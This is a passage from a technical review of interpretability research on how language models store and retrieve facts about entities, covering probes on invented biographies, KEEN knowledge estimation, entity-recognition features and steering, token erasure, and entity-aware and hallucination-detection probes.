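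*Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) interprets the effect of rewording by treating each training sentence as a labelled example, with the preceding words as the input and the fact as the label. Paraphrases give the model several inputs with the same label, where a single document gives it only one. This makes the model more likely to generalise to a question, which is another input with that label.

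### Query probing

Position probing still depends on the biography's wording. Even the first position comes after a phrase such as "was born on", and Allen-Zhu and Li noticed that such phrases could make a birth date easier to read. They used a second method, query probing, to test what the model attaches to the name itself. The input is only a start token, the person's full name and an end token, and a linear classifier reads the last layer's hidden state at the end token. The model's layers stay frozen, but training also learns a rank-16 update to the embeddings, which has about 816,000 parameters. Raising the rank to 64 brought no important benefit.

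Across the training variants, query-probing accuracy closely followed question-answering accuracy. When a probe could read the attributes from the name alone, fine-tuning taught the model to answer questions about people it had not been asked about before; otherwise, fine-tuning mostly failed to do so.

A failed probe therefore does not prove that the model lacks the fact. A model may complete "She had a professional role at" correctly in its training text and still compute nothing about the employer when it reads the name. A probe at the name, the method that *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) applies to real entities, would then miss a fact that the weights hold. An experimenter who knows the training text can check for this by giving the model that text up to the point where the fact appears and seeing whether the model completes it correctly.

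### Facts attached to other facts

A model sometimes attaches a fact to another fact instead of directly to the person's name. The work city was the hardest attribute to learn from the name because it can be inferred from the employer. When the training data contained five rewordings of each biography, with the sentences in a fixed order and the name repeated, the first-position probe read the work city with only 58.8% accuracy and every other attribute with at least 98%.

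A fixed order can create such links even between unrelated facts. In another set of biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li always put the birth date before the birth city, the university before the major and the employer before the work city, but shuffled the three pairs. The probe predicted the second fact in a pair much better once the text had given the first. Birth date and birth city are independent in this data, so the model must have learned to use the date as a cue for recalling that person's city. Using five differently worded biographies per person weakened this effect but did not remove it.

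Models that read in both directions, like the BERT models in early fill-in-the-blank tests, had a related difficulty. Allen-Zhu and Li trained one to restore masked words, and it learned to fill in "WA" from the neighbouring word "Bellevue" instead of from the person's name. It could answer questions about birth dates and majors, where the answer is a single word or several independent words, but did poorly on the other attributes.

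### How much this says about large models

When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, one biography per person was enough for the model to answer 86.6% of questions about the other half correctly. The model first learned facts from the questions and only later connected them to the biographies. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025), which used 10,000 invented people, likewise concludes that training in two stages encourages memorisation, while mixed training teaches knowledge that a model can use.

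Allen-Zhu and Li also added biographies of 100,000 "celebrities" to the training data, with five reworded and shuffled versions for each, and left the original people with one shuffled biography. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the fine-tuning questions covered only celebrities. The probes also found the original people's attributes at earlier positions. Adding Wikipedia and books instead did not produce these gains, and the gains were smaller when the two groups' biographies had different formats.

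The celebrity result matters for large models because their training data describes many people in many different ways. A model that has learned to attach facts to names may do so even for someone who appears only once in its training data, so a probe may be able to read even a rare fact at the name.

*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) argues that small models trained on such biographies store and use facts in much the same way as large ones. The tracing experiments on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J support this, since they also found facts about a subject at the last token of its name. Allen-Zhu and Li obtained similar results with the Llama architecture and with more natural biographies written by a Llama model, and they later extended the tests to a billion parameters and 20 million people.

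The percentages should not carry over to large models. The 124-million-parameter model was trained on the same text about 540 times, whereas an obscure fact may appear only a few times in a large model's training. Real attributes are also rarely independent, so models trained on real text have many more chances to link one fact to another. The models trained on invented biographies still show that a memorised fact can be unreadable at the name, since one clear example is enough to establish that.

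### When two biographies contradict each other

Researchers can also use invented people to deliberately train a contradiction into a model's weights. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) studies this conflict within memory, in which training supplies two incompatible facts. Its dataset, SynWikiBio, has 2,000 invented people. For 1,000 of them, a second biography gives a different university or employer. Niels Cavalli, for example, attends the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. The made-up names each begin with a different token, so a model's next token shows which fact it produces.

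Pham and colleagues continued training four existing models on this data: GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 1B, OPT 2.7B and Qwen3 4B. They also trained a clean version of each model on one biography per person, without the contradictions.

The models retained the first fact alongside the second. Averaged over five wordings of the prompt, GPT-2 XL gave the two competing tokens probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and the probabilities were even closer in the other models. The top answer to a single wording shows only one of the facts, but across the five wordings, each fact was the top answer at least once for 49% of the people with GPT-2 XL and 65% to 69% with the other models.

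These prompts repeat the opening of a biography and stop just before the disputed fact, for example at "University of". Allen-Zhu and Li could read even a fact from a single biography at this position. The result therefore shows that both facts are in the weights, but it doesn't show whether a probe at Niels Cavalli's name would find both universities, one or neither.

To locate the competition, Pham and colleagues applied the logit lens before and after the attention and MLP parts of each layer to measure how much each part changed the probabilities of the two tokens. Attention had a stronger effect than the MLPs, mostly in later layers. They then tested whether attention influenced the choice, using prompts for which the model preferred the contradictory fact. They ran the clean model on the same prompt and copied the output of one of its attention layers into the conflicted model. At the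 best layer, this switched the answer to the original fact in 21% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 59% to 67% for the other models. The best layers were among the last few in every model.

Choosing individual attention heads worked better. When the researchers selected the 30 heads that most favoured the original fact and multiplied their output by five, the answer switched in 84% to 99% of cases. On DynamicQA, a set of conflicts about real entities, the same method worked in 48% to 78% of cases. Pham and colleagues suggest that real entities are harder because their names and attributes appear in many uncontrolled places in the original training data.

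The experimenter must already know which answer to promote, so the method can control the model's choice but cannot be used to find out which fact is true. It also does not show that the last layers store the facts. The interventions left out the MLPs, and the logit lens is unreliable in early layers, so the model may retrieve both universities earlier and choose between them near the end.

Pham and colleagues also looked for a single set of heads that resolves every conflict. They took the heads that ranked among the top contributors for at least half of the people and copied in those heads' outputs from the clean model. This switched only 5% of answers in GPT-2 XL and 52% in Qwen3 4B, with the other two models in between, and did worse on real entities. They think it more likely that different heads extract different facts and that the prompt determines which signal is strongest.

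## Reading what a model knows from an entity's name alone

Query probing on invented people showed that a model can retrieve stored facts from a name alone, if training attached those facts to the name. For real people and places, the probe's labels have to come from the model's own answers. Researchers can then train a probe at the name to predict either how many questions about the entity the model will answer correctly or the answers themselves. Predicting the answers is much harder.

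### Estimating how much a model knows

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, introduced a probe called KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of Entities). They took 3,472 subjects, such as Napoleon, and turned Wikidata triples into about five questions on each. The probe's target, y, is the share of these questions that a model answered correctly. Pythia 12B answered 8 of 12 questions about George Washington correctly, so y was 0.67.

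The probe never sees the questions. It works as follows:

1. The model reads "This document describes Napoleon". This is a carrier sentence, a neutral text that only serves to hold the name. A name on its own would occupy the first position of the input, where hidden states often have peculiarities that could distort the result.
2. The experimenter takes the hidden states at the last token of the name from three neighbouring layers, about three-quarters of the way through the network. In a model with 32 layers, these are layers 23, 24 and 25.
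3. The experimenter rescales every number in these states so that its lowest value across subjects becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If a number ranges from −2 to 6 and Napoleon's value is 2, the rescaled value is 0.5.
4. The average of the three rescaled states is a single vector, z.
5. The probe computes a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(θ · z)

Here θ holds one trained weight for each number in z, and the sigmoid function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ to minimise the squared difference between the score and y. Without the sigmoid, the predictions clustered around 0.5.

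Gottesman and Geva chose these layers because earlier tracing experiments had found that models often extract a subject's attributes there. The exact choice matters little. In two models, predictions from the last three layers were about as good, and using five layers instead of three brought no improvement, although the first three layers gave worse predictions.

The test used 694 subjects absent from training. The table gives the correlation between each predictor and the model's accuracy on questions about a subject, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship.

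| Model | KEEN | Last attention output | Last MLP output | Wikipedia page views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Pythia 6B | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.26 |

A correlation of 0.64 means the score accounts for about 41% of the variation in accuracy between subjects. Some of the rest is probably noise in the labels, since with five questions per subject, a single answer changes the accuracy by 20 percentage points. The scores also tended to be too high for subjects where the model's accuracy was low and too low where it was high.

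KEEN also predicted the accuracy of longer texts. When Gottesman and Geva trained it on the share of correct claims in biographies written by a model, its predictions correlated with the actual shares at 0.66 to 0.77. A probe trained only on the question data still reached a correlation of about 0.6 on the biographies, so it had learned something more general than which questions were in the set.

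Pythia 12B and the chat model Vicuna 13B also hedged in a larger share of their replies about subjects with lower scores, using phrases such as "I'm not sure".

### Whether the probe reads more than the name

Raw Wikipedia page views predicted accuracy much less well than KEEN, but they are a weak baseline because a few very popular pages dominate the counts. Gottesman and Geva also tested the logarithm of page views. KEEN still did better in nearly every test, but the two were almost equal for Vicuna 13B's biographies, with correlations of 0.66 for KEEN and 0.65 for log page views.

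A probe could also do fairly well by recognising what type of entity a name refers to, since some types get easier questions than others. A film gets questions about its director and composer, while a country gets questions about its capital. In a version of KEEN that used the logit lens, the tokens that raised the score included "Movie", "Senator" and "Players". Gottesman and Geva interpret these as areas in which the models know a lot. But their examples for "Players" include Charlton Athletic F.C. and Aston Villa F.C., and a classifier given only the text could learn that "F.C." marks a football club. The study did not include such a classifier.

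A fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence that KEEN's score depends on more than the name. Gottesman and Geva used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2 7B separately on Wikipedia paragraphs about each of 20 subjects, then applied the original probe without retraining. On average, accuracy on questions about the subject rose by 0.16 and the KEEN score rose by 0.18. The name and the carrier sentence did not change, so a text-only classifier would have given the same score before and after fine-tuning.

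The training also made the model worse at answering questions about other subjects, yet the KEEN scores for those subjects stayed about the same. Either the probe had missed a loss of knowledge, or the facts were still present at the name and the later layers had stopped using them. To find out, Gottesman and Geva selected 85 subjects whose accuracy had fallen from 0.50 to 0.24 with no matching fall in score. They copied the hidden states at the subject's name from an intermediate layer into the second-to-last layer, skipping the fine-tuned layers in between. Average accuracy returned to within 0.01 of its original level, so for these subjects the score reflected what the model had stored better than its answers did.

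### Reading particular facts

A KEEN score might indicate that a model will answer 55% of questions about Napoleon correctly, but not whether it can name his military academy. Familiarity with an entity can even be a poor predictor of accuracy. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested a family of Polish language models with two measures of how widely a model's activations are spread. At every model size, both measures separated familiar from unfamiliar entities with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.98. But as model size increased, the number of familiar athletes about whom the models were reliable rose from 0 to 19 of 42, and neither measure tracked this increase.

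Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, tried to read the facts themselves. They began with a mathematical model of how a name's vector could contain the answers to several questions at once. Each possible answer has a code v, a list of +1s and −1s, and the vector for a subject stacks the codes of its answers:

x(Poland) = [v(Warsaw), v(Europe), v(Polish)]

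When the question is about the capital, a small MLP has to keep the first block and set the others to zero. It leaves the first block unchanged, subtracts at least 2 from all other entries, and then sets negative results to zero. It does the same with the signs of the codes reversed, and subtracts the second result from the first. Every entry was +1 or −1, so all entries outside the first block become zero, and the output is v(Warsaw).

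Codes of length 6 log₂ N can distinguish N answers, so a vector covering R relations needs about 6R log₂ N numbers. Doubling the number of subjects and answers adds only six numbers per relation. In this construction, the MLP only selects from what the name's vector already contains and stores no facts itself.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 invented subjects. With vectors of 128 numbers, the models memorised up to 16 random facts per subject, and a linear map could read almost every fact from the subject's vector. The researchers then froze the subjects' vectors at random values and trained only the rest of the network. These models could also memorise all the facts if the vectors were large enough, but a linear map could not recover any of them from the subject's vector. Both kinds of model answered equally well, but a probe of the subject's vector would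 have worked only on the first kind.

To test real models, Ravfogel and colleagues used the output layer, which holds one vector u for each token in the vocabulary. For each relation, they trained a linear map from the hidden state s at the last token of the subject's name to the output vector of the answer's first token, minimising

1 − cos(Ws + b, u(answer))

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. For the relation "country of birth", the map should turn the state at a person's name into a vector pointing towards the right country's vector. The researchers trained each map on 80% of the subjects and tested it on the rest. A prediction counted as correct only if the answer's vector was closer to the map's output than any other vector in the vocabulary.

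The tests covered five models, 4,610 entities and 42 relations. The table gives accuracy at the best layer, averaged over the relations in each category.

| Category | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58% | 62% | 65% | 66% | 66% |
| Companies | 52% | 47% | 51% | 59% | 50% |
| Buildings | 49% | 37% | 46% | 59% | 45% |
| Programming languages | 48% | 45% | 48% | 55% | 47% |
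| Films | 33% | 34% | 40% | 46% | 37% |

Choosing a token at random would be right about once in 100,000 tries, but a second experiment included a harder baseline, always giving the most common answer. The experiment used facts from T-REx, a dataset that matches Wikipedia text to Wikidata triples, and kept only those for which the right first token was among the model's top three predictions. The probes scored 53% to 55% in three models, while the baseline scored 14% to 18%.

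Some answers can also be guessed from the name itself. Probing the input to the first layer gives a rough check on this, because those vectors contain only the name's own tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues report the mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the right answer comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on. When the entities were people, the average over the five models was 0.44 before the first layer and 0.69 at the best layer. The models' processing therefore added a good deal, but much of the score was available from the tokens alone. Differences between relations fit this pattern. On T-REx, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B was right for 86% of languages spoken but only 35% of birthplaces, which are harder to guess from a name.

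The evidence from these five models is correlational, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge, because they only read the models' hidden states. In their small models, they changed vectors to control the answers.

### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied a simpler property, whether a model recognises an entity at all, and then tested whether changing it affects the model's replies. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state x as a long list of feature activations a, most of them zero:

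a = f(xW₁ + b₁), x ≈ aW₂ + b₂

The function f sets small values to zero. Each row of W₂ is a direction in the model's hidden space, so an active feature adds a multiple of its direction to the reconstructed state. The autoencoder learns these features without labels, and researchers work out afterwards what each one responds to.

Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model gave at least two correct attributes and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the cases in between. At the last token of each name, they calculated how often every feature was active:

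separation = share of known entities − share of unknown entities

For unknown-entity features, they reversed the subtraction. They ranked each feature by its lowest separation across the four entity types to find general features, and they excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

The best features separated known from unknown entities in all four types. In Gemma 2 2B, separation increased until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The known-entity feature was active for "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", while the unknown-entity feature was active for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

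To test what these features do, the researchers added a feature's direction d to the hidden state while the model read a question:

x′ = x + αd

Adding a direction to a model's activations is called steering. One steering experiment used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which sometimes refuses to answer when it lacks information, and asked it 100 questions about unknown entities of each of four types. Adding the unknown-entity direction raised the refusal rate to almost 100% for all four types. It could also make the model refuse to say where LeBron James was born. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly. In one case, the model had declined to give a birth date for an invented player, Wilson Brown, but after steering it answered August 1, 1994.

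The size of the added vector is a reason for caution. The researchers set α so that this vector was about twice as large as the hidden state, and a change that big could affect much else in the model. However, they also did the reverse by altering the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction. Refusals dropped sharply, which suggests that the model normally uses this direction when it refuses. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

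Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals by searching for standard phrases, which may overcount them, because Kazei found that a reply can begin like a refusal and then give an answer anyway. In Qwen3-1.7B, only about a third of the refusal openings produced by steering led to real refusals, and forcing the same opening words without steering gave the same proportion. In Gemma 2 2B, 87% of the openings led to real refusals when the steering vector was larger than the hidden state, and 30% to 40% did when it was smaller. Most of the refusals that Ferrando and colleagues counted in that model were therefore probably genuine, but weaker steering might have produced fewer genuine ones. Kazei also notes that later work by Lindsey and colleagues confirmed the role of known-entity features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

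The features affected recall as well as refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, the attention heads that extract attributes attend more strongly to the last token of a name when the entity is known. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention even for known entities, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. The two directions had opposite effects, so general damage from steering is unlikely to explain the changes in attention.

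KEEN's scores track hedging, and Gottesman and Geva suggest that models may hedge based on similar features, but they did not test this by changing the hidden state along the probe's direction. However, KEEN predicts how much a model knows about an entity, whereas Ferrando and colleagues removed partly known entities from their data. Their steering experiments show that a familiarity signal influences whether the model answers. That signal does not measure how many facts the model knows, and Gemma still did not give a true birth date for Wilson Brown when steered to treat him as familiar.

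Recognition features also can't replace testing a particular answer. Ferrando and colleagues searched for other features, at the token just before the reply, to predict whether an answer would be wrong. The best one they found in an earlier Gemma chat model had an AUC of 0.73.

Models can also claim to recognise entities they do not know. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B if it was sure it knew an unknown entity, the model leaned towards "Yes". In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), the newer models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14% to 20% of made-up names.

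### Why probes read the last token of a name

All of these studies read the hidden state at the last token of the name. One reason is that the causal mask prevents earlier positions from reflecting the complete name. After "Space", the text might continue with "Needle" or "Jam", so the model can't yet retrieve facts about the tower in Seattle. Sometimes a model can identify an entity before the last token of its name. For the Eiffel Tower, the tokens "The", "E" and "iff" may be enough.

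In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify the current token or a nearby one from a hidden state. At most positions, the probes could still identify the current and preceding tokens after several layers, but at the last token of a subject's name, their accuracy fell sharply in the early layers. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, the probes had difficulty identifying either "Star" or "Wars".

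Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model replaces information about the individual tokens with a representation of *Star Wars* as a whole. They found the same erasure at the end of ordinary words that the tokenizer splits, such as "northeastern", which becomes "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". This fits the earlier finding that early MLPs add facts about a subject at its last token, but erasure doesn't show that any facts have been added. It is also an unreliable way to detect names. When the researchers used it to pick out meaningful units in Wikipedia articles, 45% of the sequences they found with Llama 2 7B were names or split words, compared with 5% for Llama 3 8B. They tested only facts that the models could recall, so it is unclear whether erasure also occurs for unfamiliar names.

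Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested whether a model could write out a full name when given only the hidden state at the name's last token. The best models did so for up to 65% of names, compared with 9% of random three-token sequences. This is compatible with the erasure result, because a model could lose the separate tokens and still reconstruct the name from its representation of the entity, much as it recalls other facts. The method worked better for common names than for rare ones, and how common a name was mattered more than its length.

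Averaging the states of all the name's tokens made the name easier to recover but facts about the entity harder to read. A linear map trained on the last-token states of 50 landmarks identified the countries of 74% of new landmarks, and it performed worse with averaged states. The last token is therefore usually the better choice for reading facts about an entity.

### Ambiguous and partial names

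A carrier sentence contains almost no context, which is a problem when a name has several meanings. "This document describes Georgia" could refer to the country or the US state. KEEN would return a single score, with no indication of which Georgia it applied to.

Models can separate entities that share a name when the context makes clear which one is meant. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) measured how well the hidden states for different mentions of the same entity clustered. They gave the model each sentence twice and read the hidden state at the name in the second copy, so that it could also reflect words that came after the name in the first. For ambiguous names in Llama 2 7B, the clustering score (1 is perfect) rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.87 at layer 8. Mentions of the two Georgias were mixed together at first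 and clearly separate by layer 8.

Adding a clue to the carrier sentence would help distinguish entities that share a name, as long as the clue came before the name. But it would also tell the model something about the entity, a compromise NameRank also makes with its identifying clauses. Li and Shi could at least instruct NameRank's judge to reject facts about a different person with the same name, which isn't possible with KEEN because its score comes with no text to check.

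The opposite problem is that one entity can have several names. *LMEnt* (2025) points out that a text about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, may call them "Buffalo", "The Bills" or just "the team". A model might learn a fact from such a text without linking it firmly to the full name. A probe applied to "Buffalo" alone might pick up facts about the city instead.

Sakata and colleagues found that models handle small variations in a name fairly well but very different names poorly. For entities with several names, Llama 2 7B's clustering score reached 0.81 at layer 8 but was lower at layers 16 and 32, and KEEN reads from layers between 16 and 32. The model scored only 0.5 on names as different as Saski Baskonia and Taugrés, which refer to the same Spanish basketball team. A low reading for one name is therefore weak evidence that a model knows little about the entity. Testing the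 entity's other names and checking the spelling can show whether the model lacks the knowledge or fails to connect it to that name.

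## Marking an absent entity with special tokens

KEEN reads an entity's name in a nearly empty sentence. Researchers may also want to know what a model can recall about an entity while it processes other text, such as a prompt full of retrieved documents. The entity may change with each question, and a standard linear probe can't handle that because training fixes its output classes.

Suppose an experimenter trains a probe to tell which of 50 scientists a text is about. The matrix W has one row for each scientist. Marie Curie is not among them, so the probe cannot give her any probability, whatever the hidden state contains. To add her, the experimenter would have to collect labelled examples and train a new row, which has 4,096 weights if the hidden state has 4,096 numbers. For a million entities, W would need about 4.1 billion weights.

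The linear maps that Ravfogel and colleagues trained avoid part of this problem, because they can return an answer that never appeared in training. But the experimenter selects the entity by reading the hidden state at its name, so the text must contain the name.

### A probe that takes the entity as input

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models*, moved the choice of entity from the classifier to the input. Their entity-aware probe uses special tokens, called entity markers, to identify the entity being probed. The experimenter can use the same trained probe for another entity by marking a different name.

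The model was not trained on these markers, so at first it does not respond usefully to them. Zhao and colleagues train a rank-8 LoRA update to process them. Like the rank-2 change in position probing, this update adds the product of two narrow matrices to a frozen matrix. However, LoRA usually changes matrices inside the layers rather than the embedding table.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Changing two such matrices in each of 32 layers would mean training about 4.2 million numbers, roughly 500 times as many as a linear probe with two labels has.

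Zhao and colleagues first checked the probe with an attribution experiment. They report that the probe accurately detected information about entities chosen at test time, even in hidden states that contained much other information. They then used it to trace what they call entity flow, the movement of information about an entity between tokens and through the layers.

### Separate routes for stored and stated facts

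The tracing experiments used prompts that mix knowledge stored in a model's parameters with facts from retrieved documents. Zhao and colleagues found that the two kinds of knowledge move between tokens through distinct sets of attention heads. They concluded that facts compete for attention only with other facts of the same kind.

The arithmetic of attention helps to explain this conclusion. Each head gives every earlier position j a score s and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

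w(j) = exp(s(j)) / Σ exp(s(k))

If one retrieved document gives Poland's capital as London and another gives it as Paris, a head that copies capitals from documents has to divide its attention between them, so more weight on "London" leaves less for "Paris". A different head, which extracts the stored Warsaw from the state at "Poland", has its own attention weights, so a high score for "London" in the copying head does not reduce them.

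If the sources use different heads, their contributions add up in the residual stream. Zhao and colleagues found that conflicting facts persist across the layers, while agreeing facts from several sources gradually accumulate. They also report that the size of this accumulation directly determines how much a fact influences the output.

An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose recall adds 2 to the output score of "Warsaw", and a statement in the prompt adds 3 to the score of whichever capital it names:

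| Prompt | Score of "Warsaw" | Score of "London" |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 2 | 0 |
| States that the capital is Warsaw | 5 | 0 |
| States that the capital is London | 2 | 3 |

In the last row, "London" is about 2.7 times as likely as "Warsaw", since e¹ ≈ 2.7. The model would usually answer "London", but the evidence for Warsaw is as strong as it was without context. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Boer, Brink and Ulmer, 2026) similarly describes the model as settling a conflict through differences in signal strength, without erasing either source.

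Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that highly influential heads contribute to both memory and context, so the separation between heads may not be so clean. To confirm that accumulation determines the output, an experimenter would also have to strengthen or weaken the signal and see whether the answer changes.

When a fact is both stored in the model's weights and stated in the prompt, it is especially hard to tell which source the model used. A common approach is to delete part of the prompt and measure how the answer changes. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested four methods that score the passages in a prompt by their contribution to the answer. They fine-tuned three models on a set of cybersecurity documents, then asked questions with six passages each, three from those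 documents and three from documents not used in fine-tuning. They converted each method's scores into a guess about which passages the model had already learned. The best result was 52%, where chance was 50%. Deleting a passage leaves the same fact in the weights, so a passage can support the answer and still receive a low score.

An entity-aware probe reads hidden states, so it can be used even when the model's answer does not change. But if the weights and the prompt both supply Warsaw, the experimenter cannot tell from a strong reading for Warsaw how much came from each. The experimenter would also have to trace the attention heads that carried the information.

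### Placing the name before or after a passage

An experimenter can put markers around a mention of an entity if the text already contains one. Otherwise, they have to add the name as well as the markers, and the name's position determines what the probe can find.

In this example, the context is the weather report "Rain will reach the coast by noon" and the target is Marie Curie. For each of three inputs, the table shows what two hidden states can reflect under the causal mask.

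| Input | What the state at "Curie" can reflect | What the state at "noon" can reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Report alone | There is no such position | The report |
| Name, then report | The name and stored facts about Curie | The name, stored facts about Curie and the report |
| Report, then name | The report, the name and stored facts about Curie | The report |

If the name comes first, the state at "Curie" is the same whether the text that follows is the weather report, a biography of Curie, or the false statement that she was born in London. This placement isolates stored facts, much as KEEN's carrier sentence does, but the state contains no information about the passage.

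Adding a name before the passage also affects the states in the passage. Attention at "noon" can reach back to "Curie", so if a probe at "noon" finds Curie's birthplace, Warsaw, the model may have copied it from the added name. Without the name, the state at "noon" might have contained nothing about Curie.

When the name "Marie Curie" comes after the passage, the model's hidden state at "Curie" mixes stored facts about her with information from the passage. A weather report doesn't give her birthplace, so if a probe decodes Warsaw from that state, the fact must come from the model's weights, unless the probe learned the answer in its own training or guessed it from the name. If the passage is a false biography that says she was born in London, the state might encode both London and Warsaw.

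An experimenter can measure a passage's effect by keeping the name last and changing only the passage. Suppose the probe gives Warsaw a probability of 0.90 after the weather report, 0.91 after a recipe of the same length and 0.40 after the false biography. The weather report and the recipe, both unrelated to the name, give almost the same result, so the drop of about 0.50 comes from the biography's content. Comparing these results with one where the name comes first would be less informative, because moving the name also changes how much text precedes it.

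A probe can read the last token of the name, as KEEN does, or a marker placed after the name, which can collect information from it through attention. A marker placed before the name cannot carry information about it.

If the probe correctly reads Warsaw from Curie's name after the weather report, this shows that the model can recall her birthplace once the input contains her name. The question "Where was Marie Curie born?" would test the same thing. The probe can add detail, for example the layer at which the fact becomes readable, and it may detect facts that the model fails to put into an answer. But it does not show that the model was already representing Curie while it processed the weather report.

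To test that, the experimenter would have to read the state at "noon" without putting the name before it, and would have little reason to expect anything about Curie there. A text such as "She discovered polonium and radium" would be a better choice because it describes Curie without naming her.

An experimenter can also mark a possible answer instead of the subject, such as "Warsaw" after a sentence about Curie. The input then contains the answer, so the probe might respond to the word itself. To check for this, the experimenter can mark "Oslo" after the same sentence. If the readings for Warsaw and Oslo are equally strong, the probe has detected only which city the experimenter marked.

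### When the probe changes the model

Unlike a linear probe, which leaves the language model unchanged, an entity-aware probe changes the input and some of the model's computation, so its results are harder to interpret.

Researchers disagree about how much of a problem it is for a probe to change the model. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) uses a LoRA probe as a baseline for predicting a model's performance on a task. It hypothesizes that small changes to frozen weights give the most direct access to parametric knowledge relevant to the task. In contrast, *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* presents it as an advantage that its probes detect a context-memory conflict without changing the input or the model's parameters.

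*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) measures the benefits and drawbacks of adding adapters to a probe. The probes read the hidden state at each token as a model writes, and predict whether the token belongs to an invented name, date, citation or similar detail. One version is purely linear. The other also has LoRA adapters in every layer before the one the probe reads, about 95% of the way through the network.

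Claude 4 Sonnet produced the training labels by checking each detail with web searches. In a test, this labeling procedure caught 80.6% of the errors that the researchers had deliberately inserted and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. The table gives the AUC of each probe on four test sets.

| Test set | Llama 3.1 8B, linear | Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | Llama 3.3 70B, linear | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA |
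|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Long medical answers | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.918 | 0.965 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.845 | 0.885 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The adapter improved every score, but by less than 0.05. A linear probe could already recover most of the information, so judging the adapter without that comparison would overstate its contribution.

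The adapters were part of a probe intended to detect hallucinations, but they also changed how the models wrote. Obeso and colleagues noticed that, in some versions with little regularisation, the models became more likely to admit uncertainty instead of confidently inventing facts.

To limit such changes, they added a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = (1 − λ) × probe loss + λ × KL divergence

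The KL divergence measures how far the adapted model's next-token probabilities differ from the original model's, and is zero when they are identical. A larger λ keeps the outputs closer to the original model's but makes detection somewhat worse. With λ = 0.5, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUC of 0.890 on long factual answers, and the divergence was only 0.0046. The adapted model kept its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and a judge preferred its replies to the original model's in 52.8% of comparisons.

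This penalty applies only to outputs. An adapter could still change hidden states in ways that have little effect on the next token but make the probe's task easier. Unchanged outputs therefore do not prove that the probe reads something the original model computed.

For an entity-aware probe, the causal mask offers a stricter safeguard. If the marked name comes after the passage and the adapter operates only on the markers and the name, the passage's hidden states stay exactly as they were in the original model. The experimenter can also save these states and reuse them for many targets. An adapter that operates at every position changes how the model processes the passage, even when the name comes last.

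Even an adapter limited to the marked name could learn facts from its training examples or find some other shortcut. Obeso and colleagues found that a LoRA probe trained on one model's writing detected invented details in another model's writing almost as well as in the first model's, with AUCs typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of each other. They infer that the probes mostly detect signs of factuality common to different models. Such signs are useful for catching errors, but they aren't evidence that a particular model has stored a particular fact.

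Several controls would make a reading from a marked name more convincing:

- Train a linear probe on the unmodified model, with the name added as ordinary text. The difference between the two scores is the adapter's contribution.
- Test on entities and answers that were absent from the probe's training.
- Retrain both the probe and the adapter with shuffled labels.
- Compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text of the name and passage.
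- Mark invented names. A probe that confidently reports a birthplace for a person who does not exist is guessing.
- Teach the model a new fact and apply the old probe without retraining it, as Gottesman and Geva did with KEEN. The reading should change for that fact and stay much the same for others.
- Compare the model's outputs on ordinary text with the adapter on and off.

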